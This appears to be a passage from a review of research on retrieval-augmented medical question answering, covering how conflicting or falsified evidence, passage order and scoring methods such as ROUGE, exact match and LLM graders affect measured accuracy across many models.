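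When the model received both pages with the correct one first, accuracy was almost the same as with no page at all. When the incorrect page came first, accuracy fell to 71.4%, slightly below the 73.5% that a model would get by always answering "no".

Since the only answers are yes and no, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The change rate and the difference in accuracy together give the share that went each way. When the incorrect page moved to the front, about 16% of Qwen3-8B's answers went from right to wrong, and fewer than 1% went from wrong to right. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 17% went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The difference in accuracy between the page orders was statistically significant for every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

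These effects are much larger than the change of at most 3.7 points that Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found when they moved a relevant passage among weak distractors. The conflicting evidence may explain the difference, but the pages are also far longer than the passages in that study. Despite the 920 items, the results cover only 81 questions, and the significance tests treat every pair as independent even though many share a question.

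Combining these averages with the earlier table gives a rough estimate of how far conflicting evidence could lower accuracy as k grows. The estimate assumes that passages without evidence have no effect, and that accuracy on a prompt with both answers is the average of the two mixed conditions. Expected accuracy is 80% at k = 1 and 79% at both k = 5 and k = 16, compared with 82% without retrieval. Retrieval would lower accuracy slightly even though right passages are twice as common as wrong ones. These models already answer most of the questions correctly without retrieval, so the result would be more favourable to retrieval on harder questions.

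### Confidence does not reveal the conflict

The researchers also measured confidence, which they defined as the higher of the probabilities a model gave to yes and no. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

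| Evidence | Calibration gap, in points | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 15.1 | 66.5% |
| Correct page | 5.7 | 81.3% |
| Incorrect page | 45.6 | 47.7% |
| Both, correct first | 8.4 | 75.4% |
| Both, incorrect first | 16.8 | 65.4% |

When given only the incorrect page, the models were wrong more often than right but still assigned high probabilities to their answers. Their confidence also didn't help distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, which is a problem for any system that abstains only when confidence is low.

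Disagreement between sources should make a careful reader less certain. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered average confidence by 4.8 points when the correct page came first and by 6.0 when the incorrect page came first. But adding a correct page to an incorrect one changed average confidence by less than one point in either order. Swapping the order of the pages changed almost a fifth of the answers but moved average confidence by about one point.

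In an extreme case, Qwen3-8B answered "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" with yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page came first, each with a probability that rounds to 1.000.

The two pages in this example hardly contradict each other, though. According to the "correct" page, exercise raises HDL, the protective form of cholesterol, and lowers triglycerides, a different blood fat. The "incorrect" page says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". Both could be true, so a yes/no label can mark a difference in wording as an error.

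### What the earlier HealthContradict tests add

When Zhang and colleagues introduced HealthContradict in December 2025, they ran the same five conditions on eight models, including two commercial ones. These are five of them:

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
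| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4o did better with two contradictory pages than with none, whichever page came first, so conflict doesn't always cancel the benefit of retrieval. Order still made a difference of 13.4 points. Putting the correct page first didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when the correct page came last, and order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B.

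Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training helps a model use correct pages and resist incorrect ones. When given the incorrect page, Llama changed 58.7% of its initially right answers to wrong ones, while Meditron changed only 31.9%.

The later results weaken that conclusion. With the incorrect page alone, Meditron's lead over Llama was 23.0 points in the first study and 8.6 in the second. The correct page lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.9 points in the first study and raised it by 6.5 in the second, on the same questions and pages. *When Evidence Conflicts* wrapped the prompts in each model's chat format where it had one. Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this, so formatting may account for some of the difference. If so, some of the apparent confusion over evidence was a poor response to the prompt.

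### Contradictory abstracts about medicines

HealthContradict uses web pages, many of them written for consumers, whereas Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, looked for conflict in the research literature. For each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia, they asked six standard questions, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. They took the reference answers from the official patient leaflets and retrieved up to 20 PubMed abstracts per question, published between 1975 and 2025. At least one abstract was available for 1,074 of the medicines.

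To find contradictions, a program matched similar sentences from different abstracts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each pair conflicted. The highest probability became the score for that pair of abstracts. Five models then answered from five abstracts, chosen for similarity to the question, for most contradiction with the other abstracts, or for least contradiction. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average ROUGE-1 scores were:

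| Choice of abstracts | Average ROUGE-1 | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 13.1 | 16.3 (Mixtral) | 6.6 (Gemma-3) |
| Least contradictory | 11.8 | 15.1 (Falcon3) | 6.4 (Gemma-3) |
| Most contradictory | 11.4 | 14.8 (Falcon3) | 6.0 (Gemma-3) |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered ROUGE-1 by 18.2% on average, but the scores in their results show a drop of about 13%. Answers based on the least contradictory abstracts also scored 9% below those based on the most similar ones. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurred even when abstracts were not selected for contradiction, probably because those abstracts were less relevant to the question. The "most similar" ranking also favoured newer abstracts, so the conditions differed in publication date.

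The fairest comparison is between the least and most contradictory sets, where the drop is only about 3.5%. All five models showed a drop, so contradiction may well do some harm, but much less than the headline figure would imply. The study included no test without retrieval, so it can't show whether contradictory abstracts are worse than none. It also allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, so it can't show how such abstracts affect short answers.

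Most of the study's abstracts from before 2000 had low contradiction scores, but around half or more of those from 2010 on had scores above 0.6. If the classifier is reliable, restricting a search to recent papers would remove outdated advice but not the disagreement.

### Falsified evidence

*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedRGB, an early test of how false documents affect medical question answering, built from four established question sets. GPT-4o rewrote retrieved documents to convincingly support wrong answers to side questions, and the team varied how many of the five documents in the prompt were false. When all five were false instead of true, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 70.6% on BioASQ and from 59.4% to 40.8% on PubMedQA, but stayed at 71.4%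 on MedQA.

False evidence may still affect models' answers to exam questions, even though no effect appeared on MedQA. The false statements concerned side questions, whose answers probably settle a research question more often than a clinical case. When all five documents were false, GPT-4o-mini recognised only 10% to 14% of them as false. Its successors are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

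In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence that no reader should accept. They took 203 treatment-comparison questions and the randomized trials that experts had used to answer them. In both the questions and the trial reports, they replaced the real treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas, producing 809 altered items. Because every trial in a prompt contained the same substitution, the passages conflicted with the models' training rather than with each other.

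The nine models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the trials, they mostly gave the altered treatments the answers that the original evidence supported. Even when the prompt called for scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by 13 percentage points or more when the treatment was altered. Model size and medical training made little difference.

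In their written reasoning, some models rationalized the absurdity. One wrote that "SIM card" might refer to a flat material that the body could perhaps absorb. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses expressed no hesitation. Mo and colleagues also tracked how one model represented the word "toaster" internally. After about six mentions in the falsified trials, a simple classifier identified the representation as that of a medical treatment. Mentions in randomly chosen trial text did not have this effect.

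The models' answers can reasonably be defended. The questions typically opened with "Given these studies", so a model that reported what the trials found was arguably answering correctly. For an invented word, there was also no prior knowledge to weigh against the trials. The defence is weaker for mustard gas, where a useful assistant would at least add a warning. Mo and colleagues leave open when a model should stop following the evidence it is given.

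The amount of false evidence also matters. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer. The model's score fell by 46% as they added one, two and then three documents promoting a false answer. In a separate test with only true documents, the score fell by up to 8% when one valid answer had three supporting documents and the other had one, because the model tended to omit the answer with less support. A retriever that returns several copies of the same claim can therefore give it extra weight, even if the copies all come from one source.

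### Current models and real disagreements

The most recent test, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, uses much stronger models. It includes 3,602 questions from their larger collection that two expert reviewers had checked. For the substantive conflicts, the reviewers confirmed that one conclusion was better supported, for instance because it came from a randomized trial. Eight models each wrote a main conclusion of up to 60 words. The table shows how often four of them agreed with the reference when the prompt named the type of conflict and explained how to handle it.

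| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict, conditions specified | Substantive conflict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.3% | 77.3% | 4.1% | 99.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6% | 80.8% | 10.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 93.0% | 33.9% | 99.8% |

The best models agreed with the reviewers on at most a third of the substantive conflicts, though they handled every other situation well. In 69% of the failures, the model listed the opposing findings without choosing between them. Misreading accounted for only 1.5%. Stronger models chose a side more often, but not always the reviewers' side. In 42% of its failures, Gemini reached a different conclusion from the reviewers that one of the abstracts supported.

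Low agreement here doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. By definition, the disagreement among the abstracts in this group is unresolved, so declining to choose could be sensible. Reviewers also checked a conclusion that a program had already proposed, which may have made them more willing to accept it. GPT-6.1 Terra ran without its reasoning mode, and Gemini used the minimum amount of reasoning, so both might do better with more.

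The eight models also struggled to recognise the type of conflict. When they weren't told the type, they labelled an average of 35% of substantive conflicts as apparent ones and 30% of apparent conflicts as no conflict. A model that misses a disagreement can't report it or weigh the sources.

### What should a model do?

Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to contradictory evidence. Some think it should follow the evidence it receives, since that is the point of retrieval. HealthContradict prompts models to do this, but its scoring penalises them for following an incorrect page.

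The alternative is for the model to trust its own knowledge when a passage looks wrong. How attractive that is depends on the model and on the quality of the collection. Let q be the chance that a single retrieved page is correct. On the averages in *When Evidence Conflicts*, using the page beats ignoring it only if:

0.916q + 0.425(1 − q) > 0.824

The page would have to be correct more than 81% of the time. The threshold is only 39% with GPT-4o's scores from the earlier study, because that model gains more from correct pages and loses less from incorrect ones. These figures aren't general rules, but they show why the same collection could help one model and harm another.

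A third position is that the system should report the disagreement. *ARCagent* argues for this with clinical guidelines, because returning only the most relevant passage hides the conflict from the user and can cause harm. This seems right when experts disagree, or when the answer depends on something the question leaves out. It is a poor response to plain misinformation, since presenting a false claim beside a true one can make both look credible.

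Zhang, Ma and colleagues want models to weigh the sources and commit to the better-supported conclusion while mentioning the opposing findings. This is closest to what a good doctor does, but it requires information that passages often lack, such as how a study was conducted or whether a newer guideline has replaced it. In their tests, when models received the conflict type and instructions, more answers took a side, but the share whose claims were supported by the abstracts fell by 3.8 points, and the share that were internally consistent fell by 6.0.

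The best response probably depends on why the sources disagree. A model should reject misinformation, prefer current guidance to outdated guidance, and, when studies cover different patients, specify which patients each finding applies to. If good studies still conflict, it should say that the question is unsettled and which side, if either, has better support.

A model forced to answer yes or no can't report that the evidence conflicts. The open-model tests on HealthContradict compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so even a model that strongly favoured "the evidence conflicts" would have received one of those two labels. When conflicting evidence lowers the score, the results therefore can't separate models that accepted a false claim from models that would have pointed out the disagreement if they could. PubMedQA's "maybe" and the "uncertain" option used by Mo and colleagues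 give models some room to report a conflict, though they may rarely use it.

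## How answer format and scoring change the measured loss

A model's score can fall even if it gives no more wrong answers. The model may give the right answer in too many words, hedge between two answers, refuse to answer, or write something that the scoring program can't parse as an answer. Most scores combine several of these outcomes in one number, so a ten-point loss can reflect more medical errors, worse formatting or both.

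### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match is the strictest common measure. As *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) defines it, an answer counts only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, usually after software has removed punctuation and very common words. ROUGE-1 instead counts the words that the answer and the reference share, and it comes in three forms:

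Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

Precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the model's answer)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Extra words lower precision and F1 but leave recall unchanged. For the man with ALS, if the reference is "mutation in SOD1", six possible replies would score as follows:

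| Reply | Medical content | Exact match | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation in SOD1 | Right | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| The most likely association is a mutation in SOD1, the gene linked to inherited ALS | Right | No | 100 | 33 |
| Superoxide dismutase 1 gene defect | Right, using the gene's full name | No | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation in SMN1 | Wrong | No | 67 | 67 |
| This could be a mutation in SOD1 or SMN1 | Hedge | No | 100 | 50 |
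| The passages do not contain enough information | Refusal | No | 0 | 0 |

An answer that names the wrong gene scores twice as high on F1 as a correct full sentence. Recall corrects this, but a reply that names both the right and wrong genes also gets full marks.

Reply length affects F1 most when the reference is very short. If the reference is one word and a correct 40-word reply contains it once, recall is 100, precision is 2.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 40), or about 4.9. Even lengthening a correct reply from 10 words to 20 nearly halves F1, from 18.2 to 9.5.

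*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered questions about long conversations under three instructions. Its average F1 was 18.7 with one, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with the third, which asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the whole difference to answer length.

Retrieving more text can make answers longer. In *RAGalyst* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote concise answers when given a single chunk of text and tended to write more when given a larger range of retrieved text. F1 and exact match can therefore fall as k increases, even if the model answers as many questions correctly.

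A long answer may be wrong or incomplete as well as padded. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) compared concise and verbose replies from 14 models on five question sets. The verbose replies had lower recall on every set, by 6 to 16 points. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so the verbose replies must have left out more of the reference answer.

### What GPT-4o's 4.35 may mean

The MedBioLM paper gives the recall formula for ROUGE. If the scores are recall, GPT-4o's 4.35 without retrieval means that its free-text answers contained only about 4% of the reference words on average. That is hard to believe of a model that answered 87.0% of the multiple-choice MedQA questions correctly, even allowing for the help from the options. F1 fits better, because 4.35 is close to the 4.9 that a correct 40-word reply would earn under that measure, and Kim's limit of 50 tokens leaves room for about 40 words.

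The measure's name doesn't show which form Kim used. *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced the measure for judging summaries, calls it "recall-oriented", and Google Cloud documents its version as recall, but the package from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, returns F1.

The most likely explanation is that Kim's scores are F1 and that GPT-4o lost many points for writing full sentences. This is an inference, and verbosity probably isn't the only cause. A 40-word reply that contains all of a three-word reference would score 14.0, and many MedQA answers are longer than one word. The average of 4.35 therefore suggests that many replies also lacked the reference wording, because they were wrong, used other terms or reached the token limit too early. Answer format may also account for some of the gap between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model, which had learned to answer in the expected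 format.

The drop to 2.58 at k = 5 can't come from length alone. A 50-token reply has at most about 50 words, so it would score an F1 of at least 3.9 if it contained the complete reference. For the average to be 2.58, at least a third of the replies must have lacked some or all of the reference wording. If the scores measure recall instead of F1, the share is far higher.

### Losses that remain under more lenient scoring

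Comparing several measures can show whether a model stopped giving the correct answer or only stopped using the expected format. In Muthyam's experiment with FLAN-T5, exact match fell from 0.481 at k = 3 to 0.367 at k = 5, and F1 fell by the same amount. If the model had mainly added words to correct answers, exact match should have fallen more than F1, because F1 gives partial credit. The equal drops suggest that the model stopped giving some correct answers altogether. It may have replaced some of them with refusals, since the prompt included an instruction to write "NOT_FOUND" if the answer was missing, and that reply scores zero on both measures.

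The choice of measure also affects how harmful distractors look. In the test by Repantis and colleagues, using less similar distractors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact match score by 4.5 points and its answer inclusion score by 9.0 points. Answer inclusion counts any output that contains the reference answer.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, sorted 2,588 failures on general-knowledge questions for which the prompt included a passage containing the answer text. The study used four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Only 7–8% of the failures were correct but verbose answers or partial matches. Refusals and hedges made up 20% of failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 7% for the 3-billion one and 24% for the largest. Most of the remaining outputs had no meaningful overlap with the passage. More lenient scoring raised the largest model's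 accuracy from 14.6% to about 21% on questions it couldn't answer alone.

Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. Pandey chose passages because they contained the text of the reference answer, but a passage can contain the right words without answering the question. Muthyam makes this point about short answers such as "South" and "5,000", which appear in many unrelated passages. But when Pandey repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of passages, the results hardly changed.

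### Unreadable outputs on PubMedQA

Unreadable outputs account for much of the steepest decline reported on PubMedQA. In *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*, Rahat, Safowan and colleagues (2026) tested MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, on 500 randomly chosen questions from the expert-labelled part of the dataset. The embedding retriever all-MiniLM-L6-v2 searched 61,249 medical abstracts, and the model received the top 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 results and had to answer yes, no or maybe.

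Accuracy was 27.0% with no passages, 42.6% with one retrieved abstract, 20.8% with five, and 17.6% with eight. When the model received the abstract that belonged to each question, it scored 68.8%. Rahat and colleagues use that score as the baseline when they describe a drop from 68.8% to 17.6%. Compared with no retrieval, one abstract raised accuracy by 15.6 points and eight lowered it by 9.4 points.

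They also report how often their program could find no yes, no or maybe in the output. The other columns in this table follow from those rates:

| Evidence | Correct | Readable but wrong | Unreadable | Correct among readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 46.8% | 26.2% | 36.6% |
| Eight retrieved abstracts | 17.6% | 22.8% | 59.6% | 43.6% |
| The question's own abstract | 68.8% | 28.8% | 2.4% | 70.5% |

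With eight abstracts, the program could not read 298 of the 500 outputs. Of the rest, about 44% were correct, compared with 37% without passages. Readable wrong answers fell by half as a share of all outputs. Much of the measured loss therefore came from the model failing to produce one of three words, rather than giving the wrong one.

These figures don't prove that eight abstracts improved the model's medical judgment. The readable outputs cover different questions in each condition, and the 202 questions with readable outputs at k = 8 may have been easier than the rest. Accuracy would still be 17.6% if every unreadable output had contained a wrong answer, but 77.2% if every one had contained the right answer.

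The choice of model probably contributed to the problem. According to the Hugging Face model card *MMed Llama 3 8B*, the model has had no instruction fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Such a model mainly continues the text it receives, so after several abstracts it may write more medical prose instead of answering. The English benchmark results that the developers report in *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (2024) come from a version with further training on English instructions. Prompt length is a less likely cause. Abstracts in this dataset average about 240 words, so eight come to roughly 3,000 tokens, which is within the 8,192-token maximum sequence length used in training.

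Another problem is that the collection Rahat and colleagues searched probably lacked the abstract that answers each question. They took their questions from the labelled part of PubMedQA and their abstracts from the unlabelled part, and Jin and colleagues had built the two parts from different articles. If so, the retriever could at best find other studies on the same subject, and raising k could add more of these but not the source. In the test by Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, the source article usually ranked first.

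### Causes of failure and a better prompt

To find out what went wrong, Rahat and colleagues examined 165 questions that the model answered correctly with the question's own abstract but not with one retrieved abstract. They sorted the retrieved text into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting or ambiguous | 41.8% | The question is whether difficulty with everyday tasks predicts dementia. The abstract compares patients' current abilities, and the model answers "maybe" instead of "yes". |
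| Contradictory | 37.6% | The question is whether HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, involves inflammation. The abstract reports "no significant association", and the model answers "no" instead of "yes". |
| Irrelevant | 13.9% | The question concerns cytokines in pancreatic juice. The abstract measures a different substance in blood. |
| Unreadable output | 6.7% | The question is whether adults with celiac disease can come to tolerate gluten. The abstract reports mixed results, and the model writes a long explanation. |

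In the last example, the correct label was "maybe". A long explanation of mixed results could have meant the same thing, but the program gave it no credit.

The categories show why one retrieved abstract was worse than the right one. They can't explain the decline as k increased, because all 165 failures come from k = 1. Format failures were rare among those failures but made up more than half of all outputs at k = 8. The sorting of the failures was partly automatic, and no medical expert checked it. Since the source abstracts were probably missing, a "contradictory" abstract may have come from a sound study with a different result.

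Rahat and colleagues then wrote a few-shot prompt containing three short worked examples, one for each label. They warned the model that some evidence might be irrelevant, ambiguous or contradictory, and told it to use only evidence that directly supported the answer. It had to answer in exactly one word, and to choose "maybe" if the evidence was unclear or conflicting. Increasing the number of abstracts from one to five (k = 1 to k = 5) had lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 20.8% with the original prompt, but raised it from 54.0% to 59.6% with the new one.

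According to Rahat and colleagues, the new few-shot prompt helped the model pick out the useful evidence, but it is at least as likely that the examples taught the model to answer in one word. The prompt changed the advice about evidence, the format instruction and the examples together, and the paper doesn't report how often outputs were unreadable under the new prompt or how it scored without passages. If it also scored close to 60% without passages, the gain would have little to do with handling noise.

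The improvement is also less impressive compared with a simple baseline. Always answering "yes" would score about 55% on these questions, higher than every result with the original prompt and retrieved abstracts and slightly higher than the new prompt's result at k = 1. The rise from k = 1 to k = 5 is 28 more correct answers out of 500. Rahat and colleagues also refined the prompt after studying failures on the same 500 questions, so the prompt might work less well on new ones.

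### When "maybe" is a hedge

A readable answer can also lower the score without being a medical mistake in the usual sense. On PubMedQA, a model that doesn't want to commit itself can answer "maybe". Kim reports how often each model chose each label:

| Model | Yes | No | Maybe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.0% | 4.4% | 81.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 1.8% | 58.8% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 | 68.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
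| GPT-4o-mini | 75.5% | 6.1% | 18.4% | 77.6% |
| MedBioLM | 68.4% | 12.3% | 19.3% | 78.9% |
| Expert labels in the full dataset | 55.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% | – |

GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o by almost 33 points. Greater medical knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-4o-mini scored well below GPT-4o on multiple-choice MedQA (70.4% compared with 87.0%). The main difference is that GPT-4o answered "maybe" about three times as often. If the test questions had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, GPT-4o could have scored at most about 52%, given how often it chose each label. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages imply test sets of only about 114 questions for some models and 50 for others.

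Retrieval may well make models hedge more, because more passages bring more mixed findings, but these results don't show whether it does. In Rahat and colleagues' dementia example, a model hedged after reading a related abstract. Measuring only accuracy would count added hedging as a loss, even when caution was a fair response to the text.

The program that extracts the label can introduce its own errors. *RAmBLA* (2024) used only the yes/no questions from PubMedQA. When a model wrote more than one word, the software took the first "yes" or "no" and marked the output as "null" if it found neither. This method gets a label from many wordy answers, but it would also label "There is no doubt that the treatment works" as "no".

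### Refusals

Refusals need separate treatment because they are right for some questions and wrong for others. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested several retrieval systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports. Experts had confirmed that the reports could not answer ten of the questions. The study classified each output as a clean refusal, an answer or a hedge, which admitted that evidence was missing but still offered related or speculative information.

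Ordinary RAG refused the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. The more elaborate system often hedged on the unanswerable questions instead of refusing them. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, and its value would depend on whether it included the unanswerable questions.

Grading rules usually treat a refusal as an error if the question has an answer. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test with questions about long medical conversations, a reply to an answerable question scores 0 if it only states that the question can't be answered. The test scores refusals separately on questions designed to be unanswerable. Treating refusals as errors is sensible for measuring how many questions a system answers, but it gives a refusal the same score as naming the wrong drug, which could do far more harm.

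### Graders that judge meaning

Many researchers now use a second language model to check whether an answer means the same as the reference, which solves much of the length problem. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared GPT-4's grades with human grades on 1,200 short-answer responses. The figures are average scores from 0 to 1.

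| Human judgment | Exact match | F1 | Recall | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (961 responses) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Incorrect (239 responses) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Exact match rejected 78% of the correct responses, most often because they were more elaborate than the reference. GPT-4 accepted 89% of them, but it also accepted 13% of the incorrect ones. If p is the true share of correct answers, a grader with these error rates would report:

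Measured accuracy = 0.89p + 0.13(1 − p)

If true accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, this grader would show a fall from 58.6% to 43.4%, or 15 points instead of 20. Exact match would show a fall from 13.2% to 8.8%. Both scores would move in the right direction. The more serious problem is an error rate that changes with k. If longer replies halved the share of correct answers that exact match accepts, its score would fall by half even if the model got just as many questions right.

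Graders could also hide a real loss. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grading decisions on open-ended exam answers. Their agreement was 0.649 by Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. The grader relied more than the experts did on surface similarity to the reference answer and often missed errors of context. Such a grader might therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer that borrows the right terms from a retrieved passage than one written without retrieval.

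An LLM grader's reliability depends on the task and on whose judgment counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 82% to 93% on structured tasks such as extracting information, and 64% to 79% on summaries and reports. Checking a three-word answer against a reference is closer to a structured task, so graders should be more reliable for short answers than for long ones.

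Scores can also depend on what the grader is given besides the answer. When Khoeurn and colleagues removed an internal record of the system's fact-checking from the grader's material, some grades changed although the answers were identical. In their main comparison, the elaborate system scored slightly higher than ordinary RAG on correctness when the grader was given the record, and very slightly lower when it was given only the answers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

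### What to report at each depth

For each value of k, a study should report the shares of correct, wrong, hedged, refused and unreadable outputs, and the average answer length. For yes/no/maybe questions, it should also report how often the model chose each label. For free-text answers, it should report exact match and answer inclusion alongside a grader's verdicts. Clinicians should check a sample of those verdicts from both the smallest and the largest k, in case the grader's errors change with k. Any study that reports a ROUGE score should specify whether it is recall, precision or F1.

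Muthyam's retrieval measures, the hit rate and the share of prompts containing the answer, should be reported with these figures. Any few-shot examples and the token limit must also be the same in the runs without passages and the runs with known evidence. Otherwise, a change in format can look like an effect of the documents.

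## When retrieval corrects a model and when it misleads it

A model can score almost the same with and without retrieval even if the passages change many of its answers. Retrieval corrects some answers that would have been wrong and spoils some that would have been right, and the score only reflects the difference. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval, c the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and s the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Then:

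change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose retrieval corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 8% of its right ones. A model that is right half the time gains 10 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. A model that is right 90% of the time gains 2 points and loses 7.2, for a net loss of 5.2. Both models use the passages equally well, but the stronger one has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Retrieval breaks even when a model's accuracy without it is c ÷ (c + s), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and s is the share of right answers spoiled. In this example, that is 71%.

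Retrieving more passages can raise both rates, because the extra text contains more answers and more distractors. Suppose that going from one passage to ten raises c from 20% to 30% and s from 4% to 10%. With identical search results, the model that starts at 50% accuracy then gains 10 points instead of 8, while the model that starts at 90% loses 6 points instead of 1.6.

Some answers would also change if the model answered the same question again without retrieval. A careful study would therefore run the no-retrieval baseline twice and count the answers that differ.

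### Nine models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues followed their expert evaluation with a larger test of nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, the medical part of MMLU and two harder sets, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Each model answered with and without the top 32 retrieved passages. Four of the models also answered 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are published patient cases with four answer options.

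| Model | Five question sets, no retrieval | Change with retrieval | JAMA cases, no retrieval | Change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | 55.1% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | 65.5% | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | 73.2% | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | – | – |
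| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | 85.4% | −5.0 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models on the question sets and for all four on the JAMA cases. GPT-5.4's loss on the question sets is statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3.9 to −1.3 points). Llama-3.1-8B's gain is less certain (0.0 to 4.1), and GPT-4o's gain is indistinguishable from zero.

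If c and s were the same for every model, the changes would fall on a straight line when plotted against the baselines. The nine results come fairly close, all within 1.4 points of the best-fitting line. That line corresponds to correcting about 10% of wrong answers and spoiling about 5% of right ones, with a break-even point at 68%.

These rates are inferred from the line, because Kim and colleagues report only net changes. GPT-5.4 would lose 2.6 points if retrieval corrected none of its wrong answers and spoiled 3% of its right ones, but also if retrieval corrected 20% and spoiled 7%. The rates evidently depend on the questions too. On the JAMA cases, the same line predicts a loss of 2.7 points for GPT-5.4, about half of what it lost, and a gain of 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained nothing. The JAMA test also used a different retriever, which could handle longer questions.

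Llama-3.1-70B shows a similar pattern across question sets. With retrieval, it lost 0.6 to 2.4 points on the three sets where it scored above 75% alone, and gained on the two where it scored below 70%. But a low baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain. On MedXpertQA, where Llama-3.1-8B got 86.4% of the questions wrong, retrieval added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.2 on MedMCQA. The evidence for very hard questions may be harder to find, or a small model may be unable to use it.

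Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models already know much of what common medical collections contain, so retrieved passages add little but can still mislead them. Evidence that would help these models may also be more specialized and therefore harder to retrieve. MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma adapted to medicine, followed the same pattern, losing 1.1 points, about as much as general models with similar baselines.

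The researchers looked for signs that the stronger models had memorized the public questions, which would raise their baselines and hide the value of retrieval. Leaving out the few suspicious questions made no material difference to the results.

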